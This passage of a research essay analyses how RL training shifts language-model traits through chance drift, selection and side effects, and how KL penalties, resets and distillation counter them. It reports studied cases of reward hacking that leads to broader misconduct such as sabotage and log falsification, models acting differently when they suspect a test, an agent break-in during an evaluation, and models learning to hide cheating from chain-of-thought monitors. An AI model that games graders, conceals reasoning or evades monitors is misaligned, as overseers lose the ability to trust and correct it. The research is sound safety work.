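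*Superintelligence's goals are likely to be random* argues that any sufficiently capable model would pursue the maximum reward whatever its goals were, because otherwise training would change it. Training would then put no pressure on the model's goals, so they would end up essentially random.

### Why an invisible goal wouldn't drift

If training puts no pressure on a goal, we should expect the goal to stay as it is. Policy gradient methods adjust a parameter only to the extent that it affects the probability of the sampled outputs. If changing a model's goal from making paperclips to making staples wouldn't change any of those probabilities, reward produces no update, not even a random one, to the parameters that store the goal. A neutral trait such as using Chinese words can drift only because some rollouts show it and others don't.

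The earlier formula for a trait controlled by a single logit gives the same result, because each term in the update is proportional to s_i − p, the rollout's trait score (1 or 0) minus the trait's frequency. Every term is zero if the trait never appears, since s_i and p are both 0, or if it appears in every rollout, since both are 1. Soubki and colleagues note that a trait can't become more or less common in their toy policy if none of the available actions has it. In biology, an allele that every individual carries can't drift until a mutation creates an alternative.

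A behaviour's probability p is never exactly zero in a language model, but a behaviour with a probability of one in a billion per rollout would have had about a 0.5% chance of appearing in any of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts.

Shared parameters play a role similar to mutation, since an update that improves algebra may also alter parts of the network that affect the model's goals. *Superintelligence's goals are likely to be random* relies on something like this when it predicts that training would keep building better problem-solving machinery and might discard the components that held the old goal. That could well change the goal, but the new one needn't be random, and the post allows for a bias toward goals that are simple to describe. It also suggests that a different random seed might produce a different goal, which would be good evidence of chance if researchers could reliably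 measure goals.

One of Carlsmith's thought experiments suggests that dispositions would change in a more predictable direction. An altruist agrees to stack bricks for a million years for billions of dollars to give away, while a machine adjusts the altruist's brain to reinforce good stacking. Carlsmith finds it plausible that the altruist would come to love well-stacked bricks, because the habits that make someone good at a task are hard to separate from the values that go with it. If models are like this, their goals should shift toward whatever training rewards. Selection and generalization (the extension of learned behaviour to new situations) would explain that shift better than drift.

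Scheming may also reduce reward slightly. Carlsmith points out that a schemer puts effort into thinking about the training process and checking whether it is time to act. If some rollouts contained such thoughts and others for the same prompt didn't, selection could act on the difference. Over 5.3 million rollouts, a correlation of only −0.004 between these thoughts and advantage would produce a systematic push about nine times as large as the typical effect of chance. The outcome depends heavily on what Carlsmith calls slack, or how far a model can fall short of the highest reward before training corrects it.

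### Losing the habit of refusing

To scheme, a model must have an aim that extends beyond the current task, know that it is in training, and conclude that behaving well now will serve that aim later. Random changes are unlikely to produce all of these together, but a single change might weaken a safeguard. Fish in dark caves have evolved to lose their eyes many times, and one explanation is that mutations that damage eyes do no harm in the dark. Biologists also suspect selection, because eyes use energy. A model's habit of refusing harmful requests is in a similar position during RL on mathematics, where the model has nothing to refuse.

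*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* measured this habit before and after training, using five sets of harmful requests. On average, RL on mathematics or code reduced the share of harmful answers by 3.2 percentage points, while SFT on mathematics raised it by 24.8 points. The table shows the results for the largest set, 1,000 requests from the BeaverTails collection.

| Starting model | Training | Harmful answers before | After | Shift in logits |
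|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | RL, mathematics | 26.1% | 28.2% | +0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RL, mathematics (GRPO) | 62.6% | 52.6% | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RL, mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 62.6% | 38.0% | −1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RL, code | 14.3% | 14.9% | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RL, mathematics | 14.3% | 17.1% | +0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RL, mathematics | 9.9% | 15.7% | +0.5 |
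| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT, mathematics (OpenThinker) | 9.9% | 27.5% | +1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT, mathematics (s1.1) | 9.9% | 50.3% | +2.2 |

The paper concludes that RL with verifiable rewards maintains safety. That is a fair description of the average, but the whole decline in harmfulness comes from the two runs that started with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which gave harmful answers most of the time before training. In the other four runs, harmfulness rose by about 2 points on average across all five sets of requests.

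The mathematics model may not have become safer, despite the decline. A second automatic grader, which scores harmfulness from 0 to 4, gave the model's answers an average of 2.90 before training, 2.86 after GRPO and 2.76 after REINFORCE++, another RL algorithm. Perhaps the trained models still tried to comply with harmful requests but gave less usable answers.

The increase in the 32-billion-parameter model is harder to dismiss because it is about four times its standard error and the second grader's average also rose, from 1.09 to 1.35. The other four sets of requests showed no clear change, but they contain only 40 to 178 requests each, so an increase of this size could easily go undetected.

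Selection is an unlikely cause of the shift, because the model could earn no reward by complying with harmful requests. A shift of 0.5 logits is roughly what chance produced in the earlier drift calculation, though the step size in that calculation was only illustrative. A side effect of changing shared parameters is at least as plausible as chance. The direction of the shift seems to depend on the starting model. Side effects could explain this, but so could chance, because each row of the table describes only one trained model. Training the 32-billion-parameter model again with several seeds would help distinguish side effects from chance.

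SFT did much more damage to the same starting model, even though the training examples were about mathematics, so a model can lose a safeguard without any harmful training data. Both SFT models changed greatly and in the same direction, which suggests a side effect of imitating worked solutions rather than drift.

The paper's proof that safety stays constant under RL doesn't rule out such side effects. The proof assumes that training reaches the best possible policy under the KL penalty, which leaves the answers to a prompt unchanged if they all earn the same reward. In a real network, training on other prompts can still change those answers. The paper also derives a worst-case limit on the change in safety, but it is loose. Suppose a model succeeds on half its attempts at a problem, and training makes it always succeed by discarding the failures. The limit then allows the share of safe answers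 to that prompt to change by up to 100 percentage points.

### A weakness that stayed put

*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) followed a different weakness through the training of OLMo 3, a language model whose developers publish checkpoints from every stage. It tested whether the model became more sceptical of sources that described their methods incoherently or gave made-up statistics. The model's score for spotting incoherent methods rose from 0.39 before RLVR to 0.61 at the end, but its score for spotting made-up statistics rose only from 0.02 to 0.06, where 0 means the fabrication made no difference.

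Selection could explain the improvement on methods, since a model that recognizes incoherent analysis may also be better at checking its own reasoning. Susceptibility to made-up statistics barely changed over two rounds of RLVR, which is consistent with both slow neutral drift and no drift. Being easy to mislead is different from being dishonest, so this evidence is only indirectly relevant to harmful dispositions.

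### The rise in evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it may be being tested. OpenAI and Apollo Research's September 2025 study found that it increased during o3's capabilities training, before any safety training. On alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, the share of responses in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%.

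That is a shift of about 2.5 logits, which would be large for chance alone. The pattern of the increase is more informative than its size. The model never wrote on capability tests that it might be in an alignment test. In one test, OpenAI told the model that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment, and several measures of evaluation awareness rose during training. They did not rise in a second version, where scoring below the threshold would block deployment and the model had no reason to underperform. A phrase that had drifted into the model's vocabulary would probably not depend on the incentive in this way.

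OpenAI reports that reasoning about graders and monitors also increased in more recent RL runs. Selection would produce repeated increases like this. The training contained no alignment tests, so selection must have acted on other tasks, perhaps because a model that guesses what hidden tests check is more likely to pass them. The habit would then have generalised to alignment tests. OpenAI could check whether selection favoured this reasoning by comparing the advantages of rollouts with and without it on the same training task.

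The model's conduct changed less consistently than its reasoning. In one honesty test, the model privately completed a survey about its desire for power and then had to give a safety board a copy of its answers. The rate of misconduct fluctuated during training but ended close to where it began. This looks more like drift than the increase in awareness does, although measurement error would also make the rate fluctuate. In many of the other alignment tests, misconduct increased or stayed similarly high.

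OLMo 3's reasoning mentioned possible tests more often after some stages of training and less often after others. Bharadwaj and Kirk, in *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* (2026), gave its checkpoints 444 harmful requests, eight times each, and counted how often the reasoning mentioned a possible test. The rate was about 1% after the original training on text. It rose substantially with SFT, then fell sharply with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two example responses. It rose again during RLVR, by about half on average.

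The rate probably rose with SFT because the model imitated the example responses. These came from DeepSeek-R1, and 21% of the ones answering a set of safety-related prompts mentioned a possible test. Only 8% of the preferred responses in the DPO data did, which may be why the rate fell with DPO.

The increase during RLVR is harder to explain. For a rare behaviour, a 50% relative increase is about 0.4 logits, which chance could plausibly produce. The rate rose on all five sets of requests, but all five measurements come from one training run, so the same chance change could have affected them all. A second seed would be more useful than a sixth set of requests. Selection is also possible, especially since o3 changed in the same direction. The training rollouts would show whether mentioning a test went with higher reward, but the OLMo developers haven't released them.

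Evaluation awareness can also come from training that targets a model's conduct. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research attributes it mostly to alignment fine-tuning in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but mostly to capabilities training in the experimental version of o3.

Researchers disagree about how much a model's awareness of being evaluated affects its behaviour. *Verbalised evaluation awareness in language models* tested eight open-weight models by adding or removing remarks about evaluation in their reasoning, and found limited effects. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites contrary evidence from Kimi K2.5, which refused more harmful requests when its reasoning mentioned a test.

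The effect matters when comparing models before and after RL, because a model that refuses only when it recognizes a test would look safer than it is. An earlier study by the company Goodfire and the UK's AI Security Institute, which Bharadwaj and Kirk followed, found that models mentioned a test in about 3–6% of responses and refused 3–18 percentage points more often in those responses. At the top of both ranges, this would raise the overall refusal rate by only about 1 point. If a model mentioned tests as often as o3, in 20.6% of responses, the increase could be almost 4 points. Awareness that a model doesn't write down could add to either figure.

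### Misconduct that follows rewarded cheating

A harmful act that earns reward can spread without drift. In the coding experiment by Wong and colleagues, a rare exploit came to dominate because the checker accepted it. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026, METR concluded that they were mainly trying to understand how the scorer worked, which suggests that the break-in came from pursuing a high score rather than from drift.

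Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) describes harmful behaviour that was not rewarded in training. Anthropic trained a model on coding tasks whose checkers it could cheat. When the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other situations, for example by sabotaging code meant for AI safety research. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for cases like this, where training on one narrow kind of misconduct produces much broader misconduct.

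Selection explains the cheating, and generalization best explains the wider misconduct. Chance would not explain why the two appeared together. Anthropic also found that telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable largely prevented the wider misconduct, although the model still cheated. The model seems to have generalized more broadly from cheating when it broke a rule than when its instructions allowed it.

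Soubki and colleagues propose hitchhiking as a mechanism for emergent misalignment. Hitchhiking could cause it if malicious outputs appeared in training and tended to earn more reward, perhaps because the model also cheated in the same rollouts. But hitchhiking can't by itself explain misconduct in situations that never arose in training. Explaining that also requires generalization through shared parameters.

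OpenAI ran some of Anthropic's tests on the o3 model from capabilities training and found no misaligned behaviour in them. Successful cheating had remained very rare in that stage of training, so the model had little to generalize from. This supports the explanation, though the two companies' models differ in many other ways. However, in a test that strongly pushed the model toward a goal, it took misaligned actions such as falsifying logs in 95.2% of cases.

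Even when training selects for cheating, the model's motive remains unclear. As *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* points out, an AI that cheats because it wants reward may find new ways to get it when new opportunities arise, while an AI that has only learned a collection of tricks is less likely to do so. The fact that reward doesn't depend on motive matters most here, because two models could cheat equally often in training and pose very different risks later.

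### How many outputs to review

Reviewing the outputs with the highest reward helps reviewers find traits under selection, since training makes those outputs more likely. A neutral trait is no more common in those outputs than in any others, and reviewers need a random sample of all outputs to find out how common it is.

If a fraction q of outputs show a trait, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent outputs is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. For this to reach 95%, n has to be at least

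ln 0.05 / ln(1 − q).

To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a behaviour, a reviewer would need to read 299 outputs if it occurs in 1% of them, and 2,995 if it occurs in 0.1%. Finding rarer behaviours by reading quickly becomes impractical. OpenAI confirmed reasoning about graders or oversight in about 0.01% of a sample of internal conversations with Codex, its coding tool. At that rate, a reviewer would need to read about 30,000 conversations to have the same chance of seeing an example.

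These figures hold only if reviewers recognize every case and the outputs are independent. If reviewers miss half the cases of a trait with a prevalence of 1%, they need 598 outputs instead of 299. Several rollouts for one prompt may also provide much less information than the same number for different prompts. Suppose a model misbehaves every time on 1% of prompts and never on the rest. Eight rollouts for each of 40 random prompts make 320 outputs, but the chance of finding the problem is only 33%.

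Seeing one case also doesn't show that training changed anything. Reviewers would need about 2,300 outputs from before training and another 2,300 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2% at the usual 5% significance level.

Training rollouts cannot reveal a behaviour that the training prompts never trigger. A model trained only on algebra could stop refusing harmful requests, and a reviewer who read every training rollout would see nothing wrong. Developers need to test for such behaviours separately, preferably at several checkpoints and with more than one seed.

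Reading the model's reasoning isn't enough in these tests, because a model can respond to signs of a test without mentioning them. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained coding models to use type hints (labels that state what kind of data a program expects) more often when a task looked like an evaluation. They then resampled parts of one model's reasoning until it no longer mentioned evaluation. The model still used type hints 7.0 percentage points more often in evaluation-like tasks than in otherwise similar tasks that looked like real use. In a smaller model, the gap was 65.3 points.

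OpenAI also can't yet tell whether o3 stopped reasoning about graders and oversight or only stopped writing that reasoning down. In the log-falsification test, such reasoning fell from 54.9% of responses at the end of capabilities training to 2.7% in the released model, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Comparing o3's behaviour in matched tasks that do and don't look like tests would help, because that comparison doesn't depend on what the model writes about its reasons.

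## Regularizers and penalties that counter drift

Developers usually keep a model's unrewarded habits in place with a KL penalty. In theory, this is enough to keep a neutral trait exactly as common as it was at the start, but many training runs use a weak penalty or none at all. Developers can also penalize a particular trait directly, but a model may then learn to hide it instead of losing it.

### What the KL penalty preserves

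Let π₀(y) be the reference model's probability of writing output y, π(y) the current policy's probability, and R(y) the reward. RL with a KL penalty maximizes

Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π₀(y)],

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Moving a tiny amount of probability from output a to output b changes this total in proportion to

(R(b) − β ln[π(b)/π₀(b)]) − (R(a) − β ln[π(a)/π₀(a)]).

At the best policy, no such move can help, so R(y) − β ln[π(y)/π₀(y)] must have the same value for every output. Rearranging gives

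π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Physicists know this as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces its use in control theory to work from 2005 and 2007, and notes that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

In a comparison of two outputs, Z cancels:

π*(a)/π*(b) = π₀(a)/π₀(b) × exp([R(a) − R(b)]/β).

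If the rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and the outputs keep their original ratio, however weak the penalty is. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) treat this as a defect, because a correct solution that the reference model rarely writes stays rare. Their remedy raises the reward of rare correct solutions until they are as probable as common ones. But the same property helps limit drift, and the remedy could be harmful if the rare solutions mix languages, because it would make mixing more common.

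Suppose 10% of the reference model's outputs for a prompt mix languages. If mixed and unmixed outputs are equally likely to be correct, the best policy also mixes languages in 10% of its outputs. Now suppose that mixed outputs are right 60% of the time and unmixed ones 50%. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and β = 0.1, each correct output gains a factor of e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000 over each wrong one. Almost every output of the best policy is therefore correct, and the share that mix languages is

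(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.50) = 0.06/0.51 ≈ 11.8%.

Weakening the penalty further hardly changes this figure, because 11.8% is the share of mixed outputs among the reference model's correct ones. A much stronger penalty, with β = 1, would give 10.8%. So even when a habit is useful, the best policy under the penalty makes it only slightly more common. Without any penalty, a policy that is always right gets the same reward whether it always mixes languages or never does, so the outcome depends on chance and on the details of training.

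### How quickly the penalty acts

The formula describes the best possible policy, which a real run may never reach. The earlier model with a single logit θ gives an idea of what happens along the way. When a trait has moved from its reference logit θ₀, the penalty changes θ on average by

−ηβ p(1 − p)(θ − θ₀)

per update. The pull grows with distance, so random shifts eventually stop accumulating. The pull can also balance a small steady push, such as a bias from clipping.

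With a step size η of 0.1 and p near one half, a penalty of β = 0.1 removes 0.25% of the remaining shift at each update. At DeepSeek's weight of 0.001, it removes 0.0025%. The table shows the typical random shift of a neutral trait after 10,400 updates, with one group of 16 rollouts per update.

| Penalty weight | Reference model | Typical random shift in logits |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1.3 |
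| 0.001 | Replaced every 400 updates | 1.3 |
| 0.001 | Fixed | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | Replaced every 400 updates | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | Fixed | 0.2 |

The step size is only illustrative, so the comparison between rows is more informative than the individual numbers. In this calculation, a penalty as weak as DeepSeek's does almost nothing to limit random drift. A stronger penalty limits it well, but loses most of its effect if the reference model is repeatedly replaced, because each new reference includes the drift that has occurred since the last one.

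### Why real runs fall short

Developers have a reason to use weak penalties. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with penalty weights from 0.05 to 1. When training was stable, lower weights led to higher accuracy. DAPO, the GRPO variant that Sullivan and Koller used, drops the penalty.

Replacing the reference model lets the policy move further while limiting how much it can change at once. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that solving the penalized problem k times, each time with the previous solution as the new reference, gives the same result as solving it once with a penalty of β/k. Neutral traits keep their original ratios in these exact solutions, but a real run doesn't reach the exact solution between replacements,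 which allows the ratios to drift.

In the paper's experiments, the equivalence held for the score the model was trained to increase, but not for the true reward, which was significantly higher with replacements than with a weaker penalty. Two runs can therefore have the same theoretical optimum and still produce different behaviour. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang et al., 2026) also updates the reference model repeatedly, and reports accuracy up to 6 percentage points higher than DAPO's on two mathematics competitions. The method also includes a corrected KL term and a different way of weighting samples, so the gain may not come from the penalty, but the result suggests that a KL term need not make a model worse at mathematics.

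Even a strong penalty may not do what its formula implies. The exact KL divergence would require a sum over every possible output, so training estimates it from sampled tokens. Shah and colleagues studied two common estimators. With r as the ratio of the reference model's probability to the current policy's for a sampled token, they are

K1 = −ln r and K3 = r − 1 − ln r.

Both estimators give the correct divergence on average, but the resulting update can still be wrong. When a developer adds K1 directly to the loss, its average gradient is zero, so it adds noise without effectively penalizing divergence. That noise could add to neutral drift. When Shah and colleagues tried this, Llama became unstable at three of four penalty weights. Subtracting K1 from the reward instead gives the intended gradient on average.

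GRPO adds K3 to the loss. Shah and colleagues found that this trains stably but minimizes a different quantity, the KL divergence from the reference model to the policy at each token. Without reward, the reference model is still the best solution, but the pull towards it differs in strength. For a single yes-or-no choice, if a habit has risen from 0.1% to 10%, the correct penalty pulls its logit back about four times as strongly as GRPO's version. GRPO's version pulls about 20 times as strongly on average when a habit has fallen from 10% to 0.1%, although most of that pull comes from the rare samples that still show the habit. GRPO's penalty is therefore not ideal for stopping a new oddity such as gibberish.

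Subtracting K1 from the reward also led to better accuracy than GRPO's version. For Qwen with a weight of 0.05, the average relative improvement was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, which the training hadn't covered. For Llama the pattern was reversed, with gains of 16% on mathematics and 4% on the other subjects, so the results don't consistently support the idea that a correct penalty better protects abilities outside the training. The researchers measured accuracy and not wording, so we can infer little about legibility from these results.

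The penalty must also counter GRPO's tendency to make common solutions more common. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that this kind of collapse comes from maximizing average reward, and that a KL penalty only counteracts it and needs careful tuning. Other divergences might work better than the usual one, but Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have largely overlooked them as a remedy for forgetting and loss of variety in a model's attempts.

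### Larger groups and smaller steps

Larger groups and smaller steps both reduce random drift directly. Using four times as many rollouts per update halves the typical random shift. Halving the step size and doubling the number of updates keeps total learning about the same but reduces the total random shift by a factor of √2. Larger batches also slowed drift in Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar's simulation.

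Both changes require more rollouts for the same amount of learning, and generating rollouts takes a lot of compute. They also don't reduce selection. Quadrupling the number of rollouts makes a run more repeatable, but any habit with a slight link to success will also spread more reliably.

### Supervised data and resets

Mixing supervised examples into RL directly trains the model to keep writing normally. Lewis and colleagues did this with their negotiating agents in 2017. The clearest comparison of this method with its alternatives comes from Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset*. They trained one model to translate French into English and another to translate that English into German. They then trained both further to improve the final German, using RL for the French-to-English model and supervised learning for the other. The training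 data at this stage contained only French and German text, so nothing required the intermediate English to remain good English.

The table shows BLEU scores averaged over five seeds. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one. In the first row, only the English-to-German model continued to learn.

| Method | French to German | French to English |
|---|---|---|
| French-to-English model frozen | 30.8 | 36.3 |
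| RL alone | 33.2 | 29.6 |
| With a KL penalty | 33.2 | 30.8 |
| With supervised translation examples | 32.2 | 35.2 |
| With repeated distillation into a new copy | 28.2 | 27.3 |
| With Elastic Reset | 32.9 | 36.3 |

RL alone improved the German by 2.4 points over the frozen model but left the English 6.7 points worse. Supervised examples prevented most of the damage to the English but also removed about 40% of the improvement in German. The KL penalty had little effect, but it pulled the English toward a separate small language model rather than the original translator, so this did not test the usual penalty.

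Elastic Reset keeps a running average of the model's weights during training. At intervals, it replaces the current model with this average, then sets the average back to the original model. The method kept almost 90% of the improvement in German with no loss of English. Most of the damage to the English was therefore unnecessary for the task, but it may not have been neutral drift, because side effects of training, or selection for codes that helped the second translator, could also have damaged the English.

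The timing of the resets makes the final scores look slightly better than they might have with a different schedule. The researchers reset the model after 23,000 and 46,000 of its 50,000 updates, so they took the final scores soon after a reset, when the English had had little time to deteriorate again. However, after the first reset, the German recovered within 5,000 updates and the English never fell back to its previous low. In a later experiment with GPT-2 and movie reviews, Noukhovitch and colleagues found a smaller benefit over PPO with a KL penalty.

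Elastic Reset undoes drift by moving the policy back toward the original model. Recent methods that replace the reference model do not undo drift, because they move the target of the penalty to the current policy instead.

### Averaging and distillation

Averaging the weights of several runs should reduce random drift if behaviour changes roughly in proportion to the weights. Random shifts in different directions partly cancel, so an average of four seeds would have half the typical shift of one. A shift that all four share would remain. A running average within one run helps much less, because it smooths out recent fluctuations but still follows gradual drift. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, the source of the earlier proof about collapse onto one correct solution, averaged an early checkpoint with a later one to recover variety. This reverses useful changes as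 well as useless ones, so the developer has to choose how much weight to give each checkpoint.

In on-policy distillation, the model being trained generates the outputs, and its token probabilities are moved toward those of another model, the teacher. If the teacher is the model from before RL, this amounts to training on a KL penalty with no reward. It should restore neutral traits, but on the prompts used for RL it would also erase what the model had learned. Distillation makes more sense on prompts that RL never covered, such as ordinary conversation, where the developer wants to keep the earlier model's behaviour.

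Reflection used on-policy distillation to merge separately trained expert models into Beam. With several teachers, a developer could take mathematical ability from one and ordinary conversation from another, although the student would also inherit the teachers' quirks. The student's outputs may also become less varied. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) found this effect in a version where the model learns from itself using sampled demonstrations.

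### Penalties for a named trait

A developer who already knows which trait is a problem can penalize it in the reward, so that it is no longer neutral. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, a tenth of its outputs mix languages regardless of correctness, and the penalty for mixing is 0.05. The standard deviation of the reward is about 0.5, so mixed outputs have a disadvantage of 0.1 standard deviations. The correlation between mixing and advantage is therefore about −0.1 × √(0.1 × 0.9) = −0.03, and selection outweighs chance after about 1/0.03² ≈ 1,100 rollouts. Even a small penalty can thus overcome neutral drift within roughly two of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's updates.

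This explains why DeepSeek's language-consistency reward worked, with only a slight loss in coding performance. The same calculation applies to traits that accompany a penalized trait. A penalty on the word "goblin" could suppress playful metaphors in general, and a penalty on Chinese words could suppress those that are shorter or more precise than their English equivalents. Soubki and colleagues recommend tracking untargeted properties throughout training, and this is as important when adding a penalty as when adding a reward.

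Filters can also have unintended effects, as Wong and colleagues found when they tried to filter out programs that exploited a flawed checker.

A vaguer target such as "readable reasoning" is harder to enforce because another model has to judge it. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, the report on the SPAR experiments, cites an earlier attempt to train models with a legibility judge, which the models easily found ways to exploit. *Open weight training practices and implications for CoT*, a review of how developers train open-weight models, describes the same problem at MiniMax. The company trained the reasoning of its M1 model against a reward model that turned out to give longer reasoning higher scores. The policy learned to write more, and MiniMax had to keep recalibrating the reward model.

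### When a penalty teaches concealment

The best-known evidence on penalizing bad reasoning comes from *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025), by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI. They trained a reasoning model on coding tasks, and it learned to cheat, for example by making a program exit before the tests could fail. Its chain of thought often included the plan to cheat. A monitor based on GPT-4o detected 95% of the cheating when it had access to the reasoning, but only 60% when it had access to just the model's actions and outputs.

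The researchers then added the monitor's judgement of the reasoning to the reward. A little of this training made the model cheat less and perform better. After more of it, the model stopped mentioning its intention to cheat but kept cheating at a significant rate, and the monitor could no longer detect it.

The KL formula helps explain when a penalty on visible bad reasoning should produce concealment. In a hypothetical hard coding task, the starting model tries honestly in 89% of rollouts, and 1% of those attempts succeed. It cheats openly in 10% of rollouts and silently in 1%, and cheating always passes the tests. With β = 0.1, the best policy without a monitor cheats about 92% of the time, mostly openly. If a monitor cancels the reward for open cheating, the best policy cheats silently 53% of the time and almost never openly. On an easier task, where half of the honest attempts succeed,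 the same monitor reduces cheating from 20% to 2%. The penalty is therefore most likely to produce concealment where honest attempts rarely succeed, which is also where cheating increases expected reward the most.

A KL penalty doesn't have this problem in theory. If open and silent cheating earn the same reward, they keep the ratio they had in the reference model, so the fraction of cheating that a monitor can find stays the same. Cheating could still become more common, since the penalty doesn't target it.

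Models seem to need little skill at deception for concealment to develop. In OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, 13 reasoning models tried to follow instructions about how to write their reasoning, and no frontier model succeeded more than 15.4% of the time. Selection can produce concealment without this ability by acting on rollouts that happen to leave out the incriminating sentence. OpenAI therefore warns that low control doesn't guarantee monitorability if developers train directly on the chain of thought. GPT-6 Astra follows similar instructions much more successfully, which weakens the limited reassurance from the earlier result.

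### Training only on the final answer

One response is to hide the model's reasoning from the grader that assigns the reward. OpenAI says it remains committed to not applying optimization pressure directly to the reasoning of its frontier models. Under this policy, a grader may penalize a harmful answer but not the reasoning that led to it.

This doesn't fully isolate the reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori and colleagues, 2025) identified two ways that training a model to produce acceptable outputs can also make its reasoning look more acceptable. First, the same parameters produce both, so a habit learned in the answer can spread to the reasoning, much as OpenAI's goblins spread beyond the Nerdy personality. Second, the reasoning influences the answer. If rollouts that discuss cheating are more likely to end in answers that the grader scores poorly,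 their lower advantage applies to every token, including those about cheating. The discussion then becomes less common through hitchhiking, although the grader has no access to it.

Drori and colleagues tested two ways to keep penalties on a model's output from affecting its reasoning. The first uses separate models to write the reasoning and the answer, so that training the answer doesn't change the weights that produce the reasoning. The second applies the penalty for a bad output only to the output's own tokens. Together, these methods gave a better combination of task performance and monitorability than ordinary training. However, they make training more complicated and don't protect the reasoning from drift.

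According to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic has accidentally let its models' reasoning affect the reward several times. The post warns that later models could partly inherit concealed reasoning if developers begin training them on the affected models' outputs. It also notes that Anthropic's assessment of its models' risks does not rely much on reading their reasoning. In May 2026, OpenAI reported that it had also accidentally graded its models' reasoning, to a limited extent.

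### Whether to train reasoning to be readable

Some developers prefer to shape the reasoning. DeepSeek and Qwen fine-tuned models on filtered chains of thought, and according to the review of open-weight training practices, Qwen removed examples with guesswork, incomprehensible text, or reasoning that contradicted the answer. DeepSeek also used a harmlessness reward model that evaluates the reasoning as well as the answer. If RL tends to make reasoning less readable, the case for doing some of this is strong, because a monitor can't use text it can't follow. Sullivan and Koller's proofs support the weaker claim that a reward for correct answers won't prevent reasoning from becoming less readable.

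Others would train the reasoning as little as possible. Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends, as a norm, that AI companies prefer not to train chains of thought to "look nice", other things being equal. If a company never rewards a model for how its reasoning looks, the model has less incentive to write reasoning for show. This argument seems right for content such as admissions of cheating, but it is less convincing for language and grammar, where the main risk is that the text becomes hard to read rather than misleading.

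Evidence is mixed on whether reasoning stays readable when training does not constrain it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) concluded that RL at the scale then in use did not appear to reduce monitorability meaningfully. Less than a year later, OpenAI reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, mostly because it wrote less reasoning. A penalty for illegible text would not have helped with that, since an empty chain of thought would incur no penalty.

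Readable reasoning from other companies' models is hard to interpret, because a company may have trained for it without saying so. In the discussion of *The unintelligibility is ours*, a post about strange reasoning, one participant takes clean reasoning as a sign that gibberish is not a normal result of RL, while another suspects that the developer trained the gibberish away. They could settle the disagreement for a particular model if its developer disclosed what its graders and filters had access to.

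Filtering examples before SFT is less risky than penalizing bad thoughts during RL, but it can have a similar result. Suppose 10% of the examples contain cheating, and half of those admit it. If a filter removes the examples that admit it, about 5% of the remaining examples contain cheating, and none of those admit it. A model that imitates the remaining examples would learn to cheat less often but never to admit it. Filters for language and grammar don't have this effect unless admissions are written less clearly.

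The most defensible measures are therefore those that don't depend on the content of the reasoning, such as a KL penalty with a fixed reference model or a reward for keeping to one language. A judge that penalizes suspicious thoughts does depend on the content, and developers who use one will probably lose some of the evidence that makes the reasoning worth reading.

| Measure | Causes of change it acts on | Known or likely cost |
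|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, fixed reference | Chance, side effects and, to a lesser extent, selection | Lower accuracy when strong; little effect when weak or badly estimated |
| KL penalty, reference replaced regularly | The same causes, but only between replacements | Accepts earlier drift |
| Larger groups, smaller steps | Chance | More computing; weak selection matters more |
| Supervised examples mixed into RL | Chance, side effects and selection | Some loss of task performance; model copies the examples' habits |
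| Resets toward the original model | Chance, side effects and selection | Temporary loss of task performance |
| Averaging several runs | Chance | Several training runs; shared changes remain |
| Distillation from an earlier model | Chance, side effects and selection | Can undo learning; may reduce variety |
| Penalty or filter for a named trait | Any cause, for that trait only | Suppresses related traits; can teach concealment |
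| Hiding reasoning from graders | Direct selection on how reasoning looks | Does not stop drift; training on answers still affects reasoning |
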